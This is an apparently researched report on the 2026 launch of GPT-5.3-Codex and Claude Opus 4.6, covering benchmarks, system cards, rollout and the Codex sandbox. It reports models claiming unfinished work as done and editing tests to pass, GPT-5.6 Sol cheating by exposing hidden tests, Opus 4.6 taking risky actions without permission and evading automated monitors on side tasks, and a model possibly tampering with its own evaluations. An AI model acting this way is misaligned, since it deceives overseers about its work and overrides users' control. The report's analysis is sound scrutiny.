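Early users' reports were mostly favourable. One described leaving the model to run for hours and coming back to working software, with some runs staying on track for more than eight hours. The same user found that clear tests helped most, because the model kept trying until it passed them. Tobias Lins wrote that it was the first model to object to his implementation plans, pointing out design flaws before it would start building. Others found that it wrote more correct code than Claude Opus 4.6 and made fewer wrong assumptions.

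Some users had the opposite experience. One gave both models a problem that had puzzled him all week. GPT-5.3-Codex used its tools well but missed the larger picture, and agreed with him too readily so it could start building. Another went back to GPT-5.2 for any job with an ambiguous request. Users also complained about lazy shortcuts, over-engineering and instructions taken too literally. These people volunteered their opinions and worked on different projects, so their reports are a better guide to the kinds of fault than to how common each was.

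The most serious complaint came from Christopher Ehrlich, who was using the model to rewrite an existing program. He wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex, like all other models, would still claim to have finished work that it had not, and would change tests to make them pass. This behavior would mostly go undetected on SWE-Bench Pro, because its evaluators run their own tests on the finished patch, so editing the visible tests doesn't help a model pass. In an ordinary project, the tests sit in the same folders as the code, and an agent that can edit the code can usually edit the tests too.

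Ehrlich's remedy was property-based testing, which checks a general rule on many inputs instead of a few fixed examples. He ran the old and new programs on arbitrary inputs and required the agent to keep working until their outputs matched every time. This works very well when there is an old program to compare with, but someone building a new product has to decide what correct behavior is before any test can check it.

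Even when an agent doesn't alter the tests, passing them may not mean its code is good enough to merge. A METR note from March reported that programmers would not merge many of the changes that pass SWE-bench's tests.

### Where the tests stand in late 2026

GPT-5.3-Codex lost its lead on Terminal-Bench 2.0 within weeks. Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2*, a late-April copy of the official results, lists GPT-5.4 at 81.8% in a harness called ForgeCode, submitted in March, and GPT-5.5 at 82.0% in Codex. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* lists GPT-5.5 almost nine points lower, at 73.2%, in Terminus 2, the plain harness that comes with the benchmark. That gap is large compared with the 13 points GPT-5.3-Codex gained over its predecessor in February, so comparisons between companies that use different harnesses can easily mislead.

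Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores have saturated. In the official results for Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 83.1%, which is a tie given a margin of about two points on each. Terminal-Bench 3.0 followed with harder tasks. On its first release, which has 74 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 34.4%, followed by Fable 5 with 33.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 21.1%, down from 78.9% on version 2.1. Version 4.0 dropped saturated tasks, repaired others and adjusted the time and memory that agents get, so that fewer attempts fail for reasons unrelated to the model.

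On 23 February, less than three weeks after the launch, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, whose problems had leaked into training data. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks in the public set. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate review, in which five software engineers examined each task, put the number at 249. Some correct patches fail because the tests require details that the instructions don't mention, and some incomplete patches pass because the tests check too little.

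The best score on the public set had meanwhile reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. Part of that rise may come from changes in how people ran the test, since Deng and colleagues list 43.6% for a model already available in September 2025. The 80.3% is also suspiciously high. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%. Tests that check too little could explain some of the gap, but by OpenAI's figures they affect less than a tenth of the tasks. The top model must therefore have passed some tasks with other faults too, perhaps by guessing the missing details from the surrounding code or by having seen the original solution in training.

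Faulty test problems don't explain GPT-5.3-Codex's flat result in February, because its score of 56.8% left many sound problems unsolved, and later models solved many more of the same set.

METR's measure also has problems. METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, at 16 hours or more, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. The model's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, about four times that of GPT-5.3-Codex. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

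The result depends almost entirely on how METR counts those attempts. If it counts them as failures, as it usually does, the 50% horizon is about 11.3 hours. If it counts them as successes, the horizon is more than 270 hours. If it excludes them, the horizon is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research, based on other scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

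## The launch of Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.6 on the same Thursday that OpenAI announced GPT-5.3-Codex, apparently a little earlier. Anthropic claimed the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, at 65.4%, which it probably could not have done after OpenAI published its score of 77.3%. The Decoder's report on OpenAI's model also described Opus 4.6 as "just-released". OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* says OpenAI timed its announcement to coincide with Anthropic's, but it also dates the launch to a Wednesday, so it is not a reliable source for the exact timing.

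Neither announcement mentions the other company's new model. Neither company can have built its model in response to the other's launch, since OpenAI had already run an alpha test, and Anthropic had given partners early access and written a 212-page system card. But either could have changed the day or hour of its release. One developer guessed at the time that Anthropic had rushed its post out before 10 a.m. to avoid including GPT-5.3-Codex in its comparisons. Both this and the idea that OpenAI was waiting for Anthropic remain guesses.

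Both companies had reason to want attention that week. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026), a comparison published on Interconnects, that Anthropic had the lead in developers' minds, mainly because of Claude Code running Opus 4.5. VentureBeat cited a survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in which 44% of enterprises were using Anthropic in production. OpenAI said more than a million developers had used Codex in the past month. The two companies also had competing Super Bowl commercials, and their executives were criticizing each other in public. Altman called Anthropic "an authoritarian company", a label Mowshowitz described as disingenuous in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), his review of Anthropic's system card.

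### A general model and a specialist one

OpenAI sold GPT-5.3-Codex as a model for one product. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 as a general model, available from the first day in its Claude apps, through its API and on all the major cloud platforms. Customers could use it to write code, analyse a company's accounts, do research or make a presentation. Anthropic also upgraded its Excel add-on and released a preview of a PowerPoint add-on at the same time.

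Opus 4.6 cost developers $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens through its API, the same as its predecessor. OpenAI had no API price for GPT-5.3-Codex on launch day, so users compared subscriptions instead. Several found that OpenAI's let them do far more work before they reached a limit.

Opus 4.6 also had a context window of one million tokens. The window was in beta, and Anthropic charged higher rates for prompts above 200,000 tokens. A job of two million tokens would fill it twice but would fill GPT-5.3-Codex's 400,000-token window five times, so Opus 4.6 would need compaction less often. A large window is useful only if the model can find information in it. On a test that hides eight pieces of information in about a million tokens of text, Opus 4.6 scored 76%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 18.5%.

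Claude Code gained "agent teams", in which several agents work in parallel and coordinate among themselves. Anthropic recommended them for jobs that split into independent parts and involve a lot of reading, such as reviewing a codebase.

### What the scores allow

The two companies reported results on related tests, but only two of the four pairs below use the same test and the same kind of score.

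| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 77.3% | 65.4% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 64.7% | 72.7% |
| SWE-bench | 56.8% on the Pro version | 80.8% on the Verified version |
| GDPval | 70.9% wins or ties against professionals | 144 Elo points above GPT-5.2 |

OpenAI's model led on terminal tasks by almost 11 out of 89. Part of that lead probably came from the harness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company ran Opus 4.6 in the plain Terminus 2 harness. Anthropic also tested GPT-5.2-Codex, which scored 57.5% in Terminus 2 and 64.7% in OpenAI's Codex harness. OpenAI reported 64.0% for the same model, which suggests that OpenAI tests its models in Codex.

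So the harness added about seven points to the older model's score. If it added the same to GPT-5.3-Codex's, that model would score about 70% in Terminus 2, and its lead over Opus 4.6 would shrink from 12 points to about five. This estimate is rough because OpenAI trains its models with the Codex harness, and the newer model may depend on it more or less than the older one did. The higher score is more relevant to customers, since they use the model inside Codex. A fair comparison for them would run Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, but Anthropic didn't report that result.

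Anthropic claimed the top score by a small margin, which also depended on the harness. Its results table lists OpenAI's best earlier score as 64.7%, only 0.7 points below Opus 4.6, or less than one task. When both models ran in Terminus 2, Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.2-Codex by nearly eight points. Hardware can also change the results. Anthropic let a task use up to three times the computing resources the benchmark specifies before stopping it, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't give its own limits.

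On OSWorld-Verified, the desktop test, Opus 4.6 scored 72.7%, about the same as people do. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.5, had already reached 66.3%, so the large gain that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.3-Codex brought it close to Opus 4.5's score. Anthropic allowed at most 100 steps per task and averaged five runs, while OpenAI gave neither number in its announcement. In its card, Anthropic first called the test "OSWorld", the name of an older version, so a reader on 5 February could reasonably have wondered whether the two companies' scores were comparable. Anthropic corrected the name the next day.

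The SWE-bench figures are not comparable because the Verified and Pro versions contain different problems, and the Pro problems are harder. Neither new model improved much on its predecessor. GPT-5.3-Codex gained 0.4 points on Pro, and Opus 4.6 lost 0.1 points on Verified.

To measure office work, OpenAI used its own GDPval benchmark, while Anthropic cited GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. GDPval-AA has 220 tasks and uses blind comparisons between pairs of answers to rank models by Elo, the chess rating system. Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.2 by 144 points, which means judges would prefer its answer about 70% of the time. GPT-5.3-Codex only matched GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's version, so it might have trailed Opus 4.6 by a similar margin, but neither company's launch-day results included that comparison.

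### Steering or delegating

Lambert wrote that he had barely looked at either model's evaluation scores, because he could no longer tell from small benchmark differences which model he would prefer to use. Many developers described the choice between the models as a choice between ways of working.

One commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, thought the split between the companies matched a split among engineers. Some engineers want to stay in control throughout, while others would rather hand over a large piece of work and review the result. OpenAI presented GPT-5.3-Codex as a collaborator that the user steers during the job. Anthropic, in the commenter's view, had built a more independent agent that plans at length, runs for longer and asks less of the user.

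Several replies said it was the other way round. One user found that Claude Code worked with him, while Codex worked on its own and came back with opinions. Another pointed out that Codex had begun as a web app where people submitted a request and waited. A third reconciled these accounts by suggesting that the old description fitted Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and that each company was now working on what its previous model did badly. If so, the products were converging. This fits Lambert's experience that the new Codex was "much more Claude-like", with faster feedback and a wider range of skills. Earlier versions had regularly failed at simple jobs such as creating a new branch, a separate copy of the code to work on.

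Users also disagreed about whether steering was worth the effort. One argued that small mistakes grow into large ones on long tasks, so an agent needs correcting along the way, as a person would. Another user on this side gave Codex small jobs with tight rules and accepted 26 of the 28 changes it proposed in a week. Others thought watching an agent work was a waste of time and preferred to write good tests, let the agent run until it passed them, and then review the finished change.

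Anthropic described a drawback of more independence in the Opus 4.6 system card. The model was at times "overly agentic" when coding or using a computer, taking risky actions without first asking the user's permission. A user who delegates a long job may find out about such an action only after the agent has finished.

Opinions on quality were similarly split. Lambert gave GPT-5.3-Codex a small edge at finding and fixing bugs, and put Opus 4.6 ahead on usability. He had to spell out routine requests in more detail for Codex, or it might skip files or put things in odd places. Every made much the same complaint on launch day, writing that the model "still does what you say, not what you mean". Its testers found Codex faster and more reliable, but thought Opus was capable of better results on hard problems. One developer said Codex took ten minutes to fix something Opus 4.6 had been stuck on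 for hours. Tobias Lins liked that Codex objected to his plans, and said Opus simply built whatever he asked for. Another user who tried both found that Opus was the one that objected at the right moments.

These people had different projects, habits and instructions, and most had used the new models for only a few days. Some used both. In one workflow, Claude wrote the first plan, Codex criticised it and carried it out, and Claude checked the result.

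### What each company disclosed

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex is about 33 pages long, and Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 is 212. On 10 February, Anthropic added a separate report of about 50 pages on the risk of the model sabotaging its users' or its developer's work.

Part of the difference comes from what each company was selling. OpenAI's card could concentrate on the dangers of a coding agent, such as leaked passwords or hidden instructions on a web page the agent visits. Anthropic had to cover a general model that people also consult about health or politics. But many of Anthropic's extra pages deal with questions that apply equally to a coding agent, including whether it cheats on its tests, can hide harmful work from automated monitors, or behaves better when it notices someone is testing it.

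Anthropic also kept correcting the system card after release. When a better method for detecting cheating found three more cases on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Anthropic lowered the model's score from 53.1% to 53.0%. The change is trivial, but it lets outsiders see how the company arrived at its numbers.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 was much longer than OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex, but it did not always provide more evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with an early snapshot of Opus 4.6. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of the model because its output so often mentioned being in a test that Apollo would have needed more time. OpenAI's card does include an assessment by Apollo, which found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotaging AI research than any model Apollo had tested before.

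### Brown's criticism and Calvin's reply

The longer card gave critics more material. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, criticised the improvised way Anthropic had decided Opus 4.6 was safe to release, but credited the company for being open about it.

Anthropic's equivalent of the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version then in force, a model crosses a threshold called AI R&D-4 if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic had planned to rule this out with benchmark tasks, but Opus 4.6 roughly reached the limits set for them. In one task, making low-level code run faster, it achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental harness. Anthropic's limit for that task was 300-fold, which it equated to 40 hours of an expert's work.

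So the decision rested mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher, even with better tools in the near future. At first, though, only eleven thought this was unlikely within three months, while three thought it was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five who disagreed and reported that each either had a different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection.

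Mowshowitz objected that people who get a follow-up question about an inconvenient answer may feel pressure to change it. He also objected that the survey asked whether replacement was more likely than not, when ruling out a danger requires showing that it is very unlikely. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 30% would all answer no. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, similarly concludes that the staff survey in that report provides little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its size and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

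Anthropic's best defence is that it did not rely on the survey alone. Crossing the AI R&D-4 threshold would have required a level of security that Opus 4.6 already had and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic had promised to write sabotage reports to that standard for new frontier models more capable than Opus 4.5, so that its compliance would not depend on a subjective judgment. That makes the survey less important, though the report came out five days after the model, too late for outsiders to examine it before the release.

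Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, agreed that Brown's point was valid but asked why it did not apply with "at least equal force" to OpenAI's own judgment about the long-range autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex. Long-range autonomy is the ability to pursue a goal over long periods without human help. OpenAI had no finished test for it and relied on indirect measures, which soon led to accusations that the company had broken California law.

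Calvin's reply doesn't answer Brown's criticism, but it shows that Anthropic wasn't the only company with this problem. OpenAI and Anthropic had both written rules that depended on measuring autonomy, and both released a model on the same day without a good way to measure it. Brown could criticise Anthropic in such detail because the company had published the split in its survey.

### Claude's part in its own development

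OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.3-Codex was instrumental in creating itself got far more attention than a very similar account on page 15 of Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively, through Claude Code, to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure", though the company did not say what caused the pressure.

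Anthropic names the model that did the work, whereas OpenAI often wrote only "Codex". The kind of work is the same, since OpenAI's team had also used early versions of its model to diagnose test results. But OpenAI presented this as an achievement, while Anthropic listed it as a risk because a model with bad goals could influence the system meant to measure its abilities.

Suppose a test counts an attempt as failed when the agent runs out of time. A model asked to repair the test could shorten the time limit, which would lower its own score and might keep it below a safety threshold. An honest mistake could have the same effect, and a hurried reviewer could miss either. Anthropic warned that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

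Anthropic did not think the risk was significant for Opus 4.6. It considered models trained by its current methods unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and its tests had found no evidence that this model had any. The second reason is partly circular, because some of those tests may have run on infrastructure that the model had helped to repair. Outside testers could have provided a more independent check, but they had little time. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors, a skill that tampering would require. None of this is evidence that the model tampered with anything. Anthropic said it was still developing ways to reduce the risk.

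Anthropic also made broader claims about Claude's role. "We build Claude with Claude," it wrote in its announcement, adding that its engineers write code with Claude Code every day and try each new model on their own work first. A week after the launch, Nolan reported that the company had told Fortune that AI generated 70% to 90% of its code. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said his team had built Claude Cowork, a version of the tool for people who don't program, in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code. In *GPT 5.3 Codex, OpenAI's new agentic coding model, helped create itself*, Kundu also mentioned Cowork alongside OpenAI's claim.

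Cowork is an application, though, and building an application quickly is different from improving the model it uses. Cowork was also already on sale when Opus 4.6 came out, so an earlier public Claude model or an unreleased one must have done the work. The statements about Anthropic's code are also about Claude in general rather than Opus 4.6 specifically.

The same survey of 16 employees also estimated how much the new model helped, which OpenAI's launch post did not. Answers ranged from a 30% gain in productivity to 700%, with a median of 100%, meaning that the typical respondent felt twice as productive. The mean was 152%, but if only one person answered 700%, leaving that answer out would reduce it to about 115%. People tend to overestimate such gains, and the sample was small and drawn from the company that sells the tool. Respondents also said the model was poor at managing a week-long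 task by itself, weighing the organisation's priorities and changing a plan when new information arrived, and several said it had no "taste" for simple solutions.

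## Why the model was available only in Codex, and the Mac app

On launch day, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex to people on paid ChatGPT plans, who could use it in the Codex desktop app, on the command line, in a code editor extension and on the web. The announcement did not extend the model to free users, although OpenAI had temporarily opened Codex to them three days earlier. Developers could not yet call the model from their own software, as they could Claude Opus 4.6, which was available that day through Anthropic's API and the major cloud platforms. OpenAI wrote only that it was working to "safely enable API access soon".

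### Why OpenAI held back the API

The word "safely" suggests a security concern. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity, and Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, linked the delay to this rating, because full API access would let people automate the model at scale. Codex users work through ChatGPT accounts, which OpenAI can limit or suspend. A program that calls the API can start thousands of jobs, and if it is part of a company's product, OpenAI may not know which customer sent a given request. The restriction made large-scale use harder but did not rule out automation, since subscribers could already schedule jobs in the desktop app.

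A second explanation is that OpenAI built the model specifically for coding. OpenAI did not give this as a reason for the delay, but its developer page describes the model as optimised for coding tasks "in Codex or similar environments", and the system card says it is not meant for conversation. A model trained to work in one harness may do worse in another company's software, so it makes sense to release it first where it works best.

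OpenAI's earlier releases support this second explanation. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5-Codex*, called that model "half-released" because OpenAI had added it to its command-line tool but not to the API, which it reached later that month. GPT-5.2-Codex reached subscribers on 18 December 2025 and the API 27 days later, on 14 January. For GPT-5.3-Codex the gap was 19 days, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. So OpenAI kept the model it treated as High out of the API for less time than its predecessor, which it had rated below High. The rating may still have affected the conditions of the release, but a delay of a few weeks was normal for a Codex model.

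### What outsiders could not test

The restriction affected independent testers the most. They normally use an API because it lets them run every model in the same harness, with the same instructions, and record how many tokens each one uses. Until 9 February, most of them could run GPT-5.3-Codex only inside Codex, which made it hard to separate the model's effect on the results from the harness's. Other companies' coding tools then began to offer it, but testers could not run it in their own harnesses until the API opened on 24 February. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the Codex harness had added about seven points to GPT-5.2-Codex's score, and outsiders could not easily tell how much of the new model's 77.3% also came from the harness.

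Subscriptions are also a poor way to run a benchmark. Attempting each of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks five times takes 445 agent sessions, and ChatGPT plans limit usage. Testers couldn't calculate the cost per solved task either, because the model had no price per token.

A few organisations had access sooner. Irregular and Apollo Research tested the model before its release, and METR published its time-horizon estimate before the API opened. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, wrote that the model had reached new highs on GitHub's own benchmarks, but gave no scores. Everyone else had to rely largely on OpenAI's numbers and their own impressions when judging the claim that the model had helped create itself. Ball had published both parts of his essay on recursive self-improvement before ordinary developers could run the model in their own harnesses.

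### How access widened

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 5 February 2026 | Paid ChatGPT plans, in Codex only |
| 9 February | Cursor, GitHub Copilot and VS Code |
| 24 February | OpenAI's API |
| 25 February | Copilot Chat on GitHub's website and in Visual Studio |
| 17 May | Base model for GitHub's business customers |
| 1 October | OpenAI announces the model's retirement from the API |
| 4 February 2027 | GitHub's guarantee of availability ends |
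| 1 April 2027 | API shutdown |

Altman announced the first step in widening access on 9 February, when other companies could begin offering the model in their own products, including the code editor Cursor and GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. People could already use it in VS Code, another code editor, through OpenAI's extension. GitHub introduced the model gradually to paying Copilot users, and business customers got it only if an administrator switched it on (GitHub, 2026).

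OpenAI charged $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens for GPT-5.3-Codex through its API, with no free tier. Microsoft began offering the model on its Foundry platform at about the same time, as reported in Neowin's *OpenAI's latest GPT-5.3-Codex and audio models now on Microsoft Foundry*. Claude Opus 4.6 cost nearly three times as much per input token and almost twice as much per output token, though the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens each model uses.

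Input that OpenAI's servers had already processed and cached cost a tenth of the normal price. If an agent makes 50 passes on a job and sends 2.95 million tokens, of which only 108,000 are new, the input costs about $0.69 with perfect caching and $5.16 with none. The low cache hit rates that OpenAI's engineers had used Codex to investigate would therefore have raised customers' bills.

In March, GitHub (2026) chose GPT-5.3-Codex as its first "long-term support" model, promising to keep it available to business customers for a year from launch. GitHub said that a large share of the code the model wrote for these customers survived, which presumably means that people kept it, but published no figure. GitHub's *GPT-5.3-Codex is now the base model for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) explains that the base model is the one an organisation gets until it has approved others. GPT-5.3-Codex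 had become that default by May, though OpenAI had kept it out of its API in early February.

As of December 2026, developers can still use GPT-5.3-Codex through the API. OpenAI lists it as deprecated, meaning the company has set a date for its removal, and recommends GPT-6 Sol as the replacement.

### The Mac app

OpenAI released the Codex app for Mac on 2 February, three days before the model, and a Windows version on 4 March. Willison (2026) had used the app for a few days before its release, and in *Introducing the Codex app* he described it as a good interface to the command-line agent with some new features. *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (Kahn, 2026) reported that more than a million people had downloaded the app by early March.

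The app's main purpose is to let one person direct several agents. Each agent works in its own thread, and the app groups threads by project. The app can give each agent a worktree, a separate working copy of the code, so that agents editing the same files don't interfere with each other. The user can inspect an agent's changes, comment on them or open them in an editor before adding them to the main copy.

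Users can also create and manage skills in the app, which are packages of instructions that can include reference material and small programs. A team might write one that explains how it names files, which tests it runs and how it publishes a new version of its website. The user can ask for a skill by name or let Codex decide when to use it. OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* (2026) says the company had built hundreds of skills for its own staff, including some for running evaluations and "babysitting training runs". This adds a little to OpenAI's account of how Codex helped to build GPT-5.3-Codex. Monitoring a training run had become routine enough for people to write down the procedure, and the agent was following their method.

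An automation runs a set of instructions, with or without a skill, on a schedule. The results go into a queue for someone to review. OpenAI used automations to sort new bug reports, summarise failed tests and prepare daily notes on software releases. At launch, automations ran only while the user's computer was on, and OpenAI planned to move them to its own servers.

OpenAI demonstrated the app with a kart-racing game that Codex built using more than seven million tokens. Codex programmed the game and tested it by playing it, but people supplied most of the design. OpenAI understated their contribution when it credited the result to "just one initial user prompt". That prompt specified eight tracks, eight characters, seven computer-controlled opponents and speed boosts lasting 0.7, 1.1 and 1.5 seconds. OpenAI then kept the agent going with messages drawn at random from a list of ten, including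 an instruction to play the game, find missing features and add them.

### A session with three agents

Suppose a programmer looks after a small hotel's booking website. She wants to fix a bug that shifts some arrival dates by a day, add a button that exports bookings to a spreadsheet, and replace an outdated payment library. A session in the app might go like this:

1. She opens the project, starts a thread for each job and gives each agent its own worktree.
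2. The first agent writes a test that reproduces the date bug, then looks for the cause. The second asks which columns the spreadsheet needs, and she answers while the others carry on.
3. The third agent needs to download the new payment library. The sandbox blocks its connection to the internet, so it asks for permission, and she approves that one command.
4. The first agent finishes. She reads its changes, objects to one line, waits for a correction and adds the result to the main copy.
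5. The second agent has also edited the file that formats dates. She asks it to bring its worktree up to date, reconcile the two versions and run the tests again.

Worktrees stop the agents from overwriting each other's work as they go, but someone still has to combine the results.

If each job takes an agent 40 minutes, and the programmer needs five minutes to explain it and ten to review it, doing the three jobs one after another takes 165 minutes. If the agents work in parallel, she finishes explaining the jobs at minute 15, the first agent finishes at minute 45, and she completes the last review at minute 75. A fourth agent would fill most of her idle time. With more than four, finished work would start to pile up, because every job still needs 15 minutes of her attention. Engineers on the Codex team ran four to eight agents at once, which is possible if the jobs are longer or the reviews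 shorter, and they also complained of having too much code to review.

### The sandbox and the files inside it

An agent that can run commands can do damage, so Codex runs it in a sandbox, a restricted environment that the agent cannot leave by itself. By default, the sandbox blocks network access and lets the agent edit files only in the current project's folder. If a command fails because of these limits, the user can approve running it outside the sandbox. Users can also set rules that automatically allow particular commands.

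On a Mac, Codex enforces the limits with Seatbelt, a security feature built into macOS, and it uses similar features on Linux and Windows. On the web, the agent works in an isolated container on OpenAI's servers, away from the user's computer.

Blocking an agent's network access protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file for the agent to follow. It also makes it harder for the agent to send passwords or private code to someone else. But many ordinary jobs need a download, and users told OpenAI they wanted to decide for themselves, so the web version lets them choose which sites the agent may reach for each project. The protection depends on those choices, and a user who approves every request without reading it has very little.

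The sandbox also does not protect files inside the workspace, because the agent needs to be able to change them. OpenAI gives the example of a request to "clean the folder", which an agent might carry out with a command that permanently deletes files. A request to "reset the branch" can likewise erase changes the user has not saved to the project's history.

An agent that finds a file in an unexpected state may also treat the user's own edits as a mistake and undo them. To discourage this, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user and rewarded it for leaving conflicting edits alone. In the command-line tool, OpenAI also instructed the agent to ask about a conflict before continuing.

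GPT-5.3-Codex scored 88% on OpenAI's test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions, up from 66% and then 76% for the two Codex models before it. Its failure rate was half the previous model's, 12% compared with 24%. That is a large improvement, but not enough to make unsaved work safe. If a day's work included three conflicts like those in the test, a model that failed 12% of the time would mishandle at least one of them on 32% of days, compared with 56% for a model that failed 24% of the time. Conflicts as difficult as the test's may be rarer than that in practice. But OpenAI trained the model for almost exactly the situation it tested, so the score may overstate how reliably the model protects other kinds of data.

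### From a coding app to a part of ChatGPT

By early March, Codex had more than 1.6 million weekly users, and OpenAI told Kahn that the number had more than tripled with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. Weekly token use had grown fivefold, so the average user was also doing more with Codex. In June, however, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) measured the growth from the launch of the desktop app. The app and the model came out three days apart, and OpenAI had just opened Codex to free users and doubled the limits for paying ones, so nobody can tell from these figures how many people came for the model.

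Sottiaux told Kahn that there was "very little that is specific to coding" in the agent, since code can also control spreadsheets and other software. By June, about a fifth of Codex users were knowledge workers rather than developers. On 9 July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks built on Codex technology and powered by GPT-5.6, and merged the Codex app into a new ChatGPT desktop app. In *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*, OpenAI told existing users to update Codex as usual, which would turn it into the new app and keep their projects intact. The new app kept Codex as its view for software development, next to Chat and Work.

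The merger also changed what OpenAI counted:

| Time in 2026 | Weekly users | Products counted |
|---|---|---|
| February | Under 1 million | Codex |
| Early March | More than 1.6 million | Codex |
| Early June | More than 5 million | Codex |
| Mid-July | About 8 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| Late September | More than 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

The February and July figures come from 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, whose headline presents them as a sevenfold rise in Codex users. But the July figure includes people who used only ChatGPT Work, a product that did not exist in February. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) gives the last figure for Codex alone, more than five million users on the day of the merger, including over a million who used it for work outside software development. The September total, from IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景*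 (2026), is an even weaker measure of demand for a coding agent, because by then anyone with the ChatGPT desktop app had both products. GPT-5.3-Codex can account for little of the later growth in any case, since OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 on 5 March.

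## The faster Spark version on Cerebras chips

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on 12 February 2026, a week after GPT-5.3-Codex. Spark is a separate, smaller model, not a faster setting of GPT-5.3-Codex. It runs on Cerebras chips and generates more than 1,000 tokens a second. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes it as the company's first model for real-time coding, in which a programmer asks for a small change, sees it almost at once and asks for the next.

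OpenAI offered Spark as a research preview to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the Codex app, on the command line and in VS Code. A few companies also had access through the API. Spark handled only text, so it could not process screenshots of the pages it was editing. Its context window held 128,000 tokens, less than a third of GPT-5.3-Codex's 400,000. Usage did not count towards subscribers' normal limits, but OpenAI warned of queues at busy times. In *GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*, Vaughan (2026) calls the model a "distillate", meaning a small model trained to imitate a larger one. OpenAI described it only as a smaller version and did not give its size.

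Spark had the same safety training as OpenAI's main models. After its standard tests, OpenAI decided that Spark had no plausible chance of reaching High capability in biology or in cybersecurity, where it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High. OpenAI did not mention self-improvement for Spark, but it had already ruled out High capability in that area for GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Why memory limits the speed

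A model generates text one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. The processor needs the model's weights for every token, and a GPU keeps most of these in memory outside the processor. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, written for Cerebras, explains that moving the weights between memory and the processor is the bottleneck for large models on GPUs. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver each second, therefore limits their speed.

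Chipmakers normally cut a silicon disc, called a wafer, into many chips. Cerebras turns the whole wafer into one chip the size of a dinner plate, with 56 times the area of Nvidia's largest GPU. About half of that area is SRAM, fast memory that sits beside the arithmetic circuits. According to 虎嗅网's *Cerebras上市市值600亿美元，晶圆级芯片对赌蒸馏速度* (2026), this memory holds 44 gigabytes and delivers 21 petabytes a second, about a thousand times the bandwidth of a GPU's memory.

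A GPU with a thousandth of the wafer's bandwidth, 21 terabytes a second, needs about 1.9 milliseconds to read all the weights of a 40-gigabyte model once, so a single user can get at most 525 tokens a second. The wafer could read the same weights 525,000 times a second. Spark is far slower than that, which suggests that the main limit on the wafer is no longer memory but something else, such as the arithmetic or the movement of results across the chip. Engineers can also split a model over several GPUs that each read part of it, but the GPUs then have to exchange results for every token.

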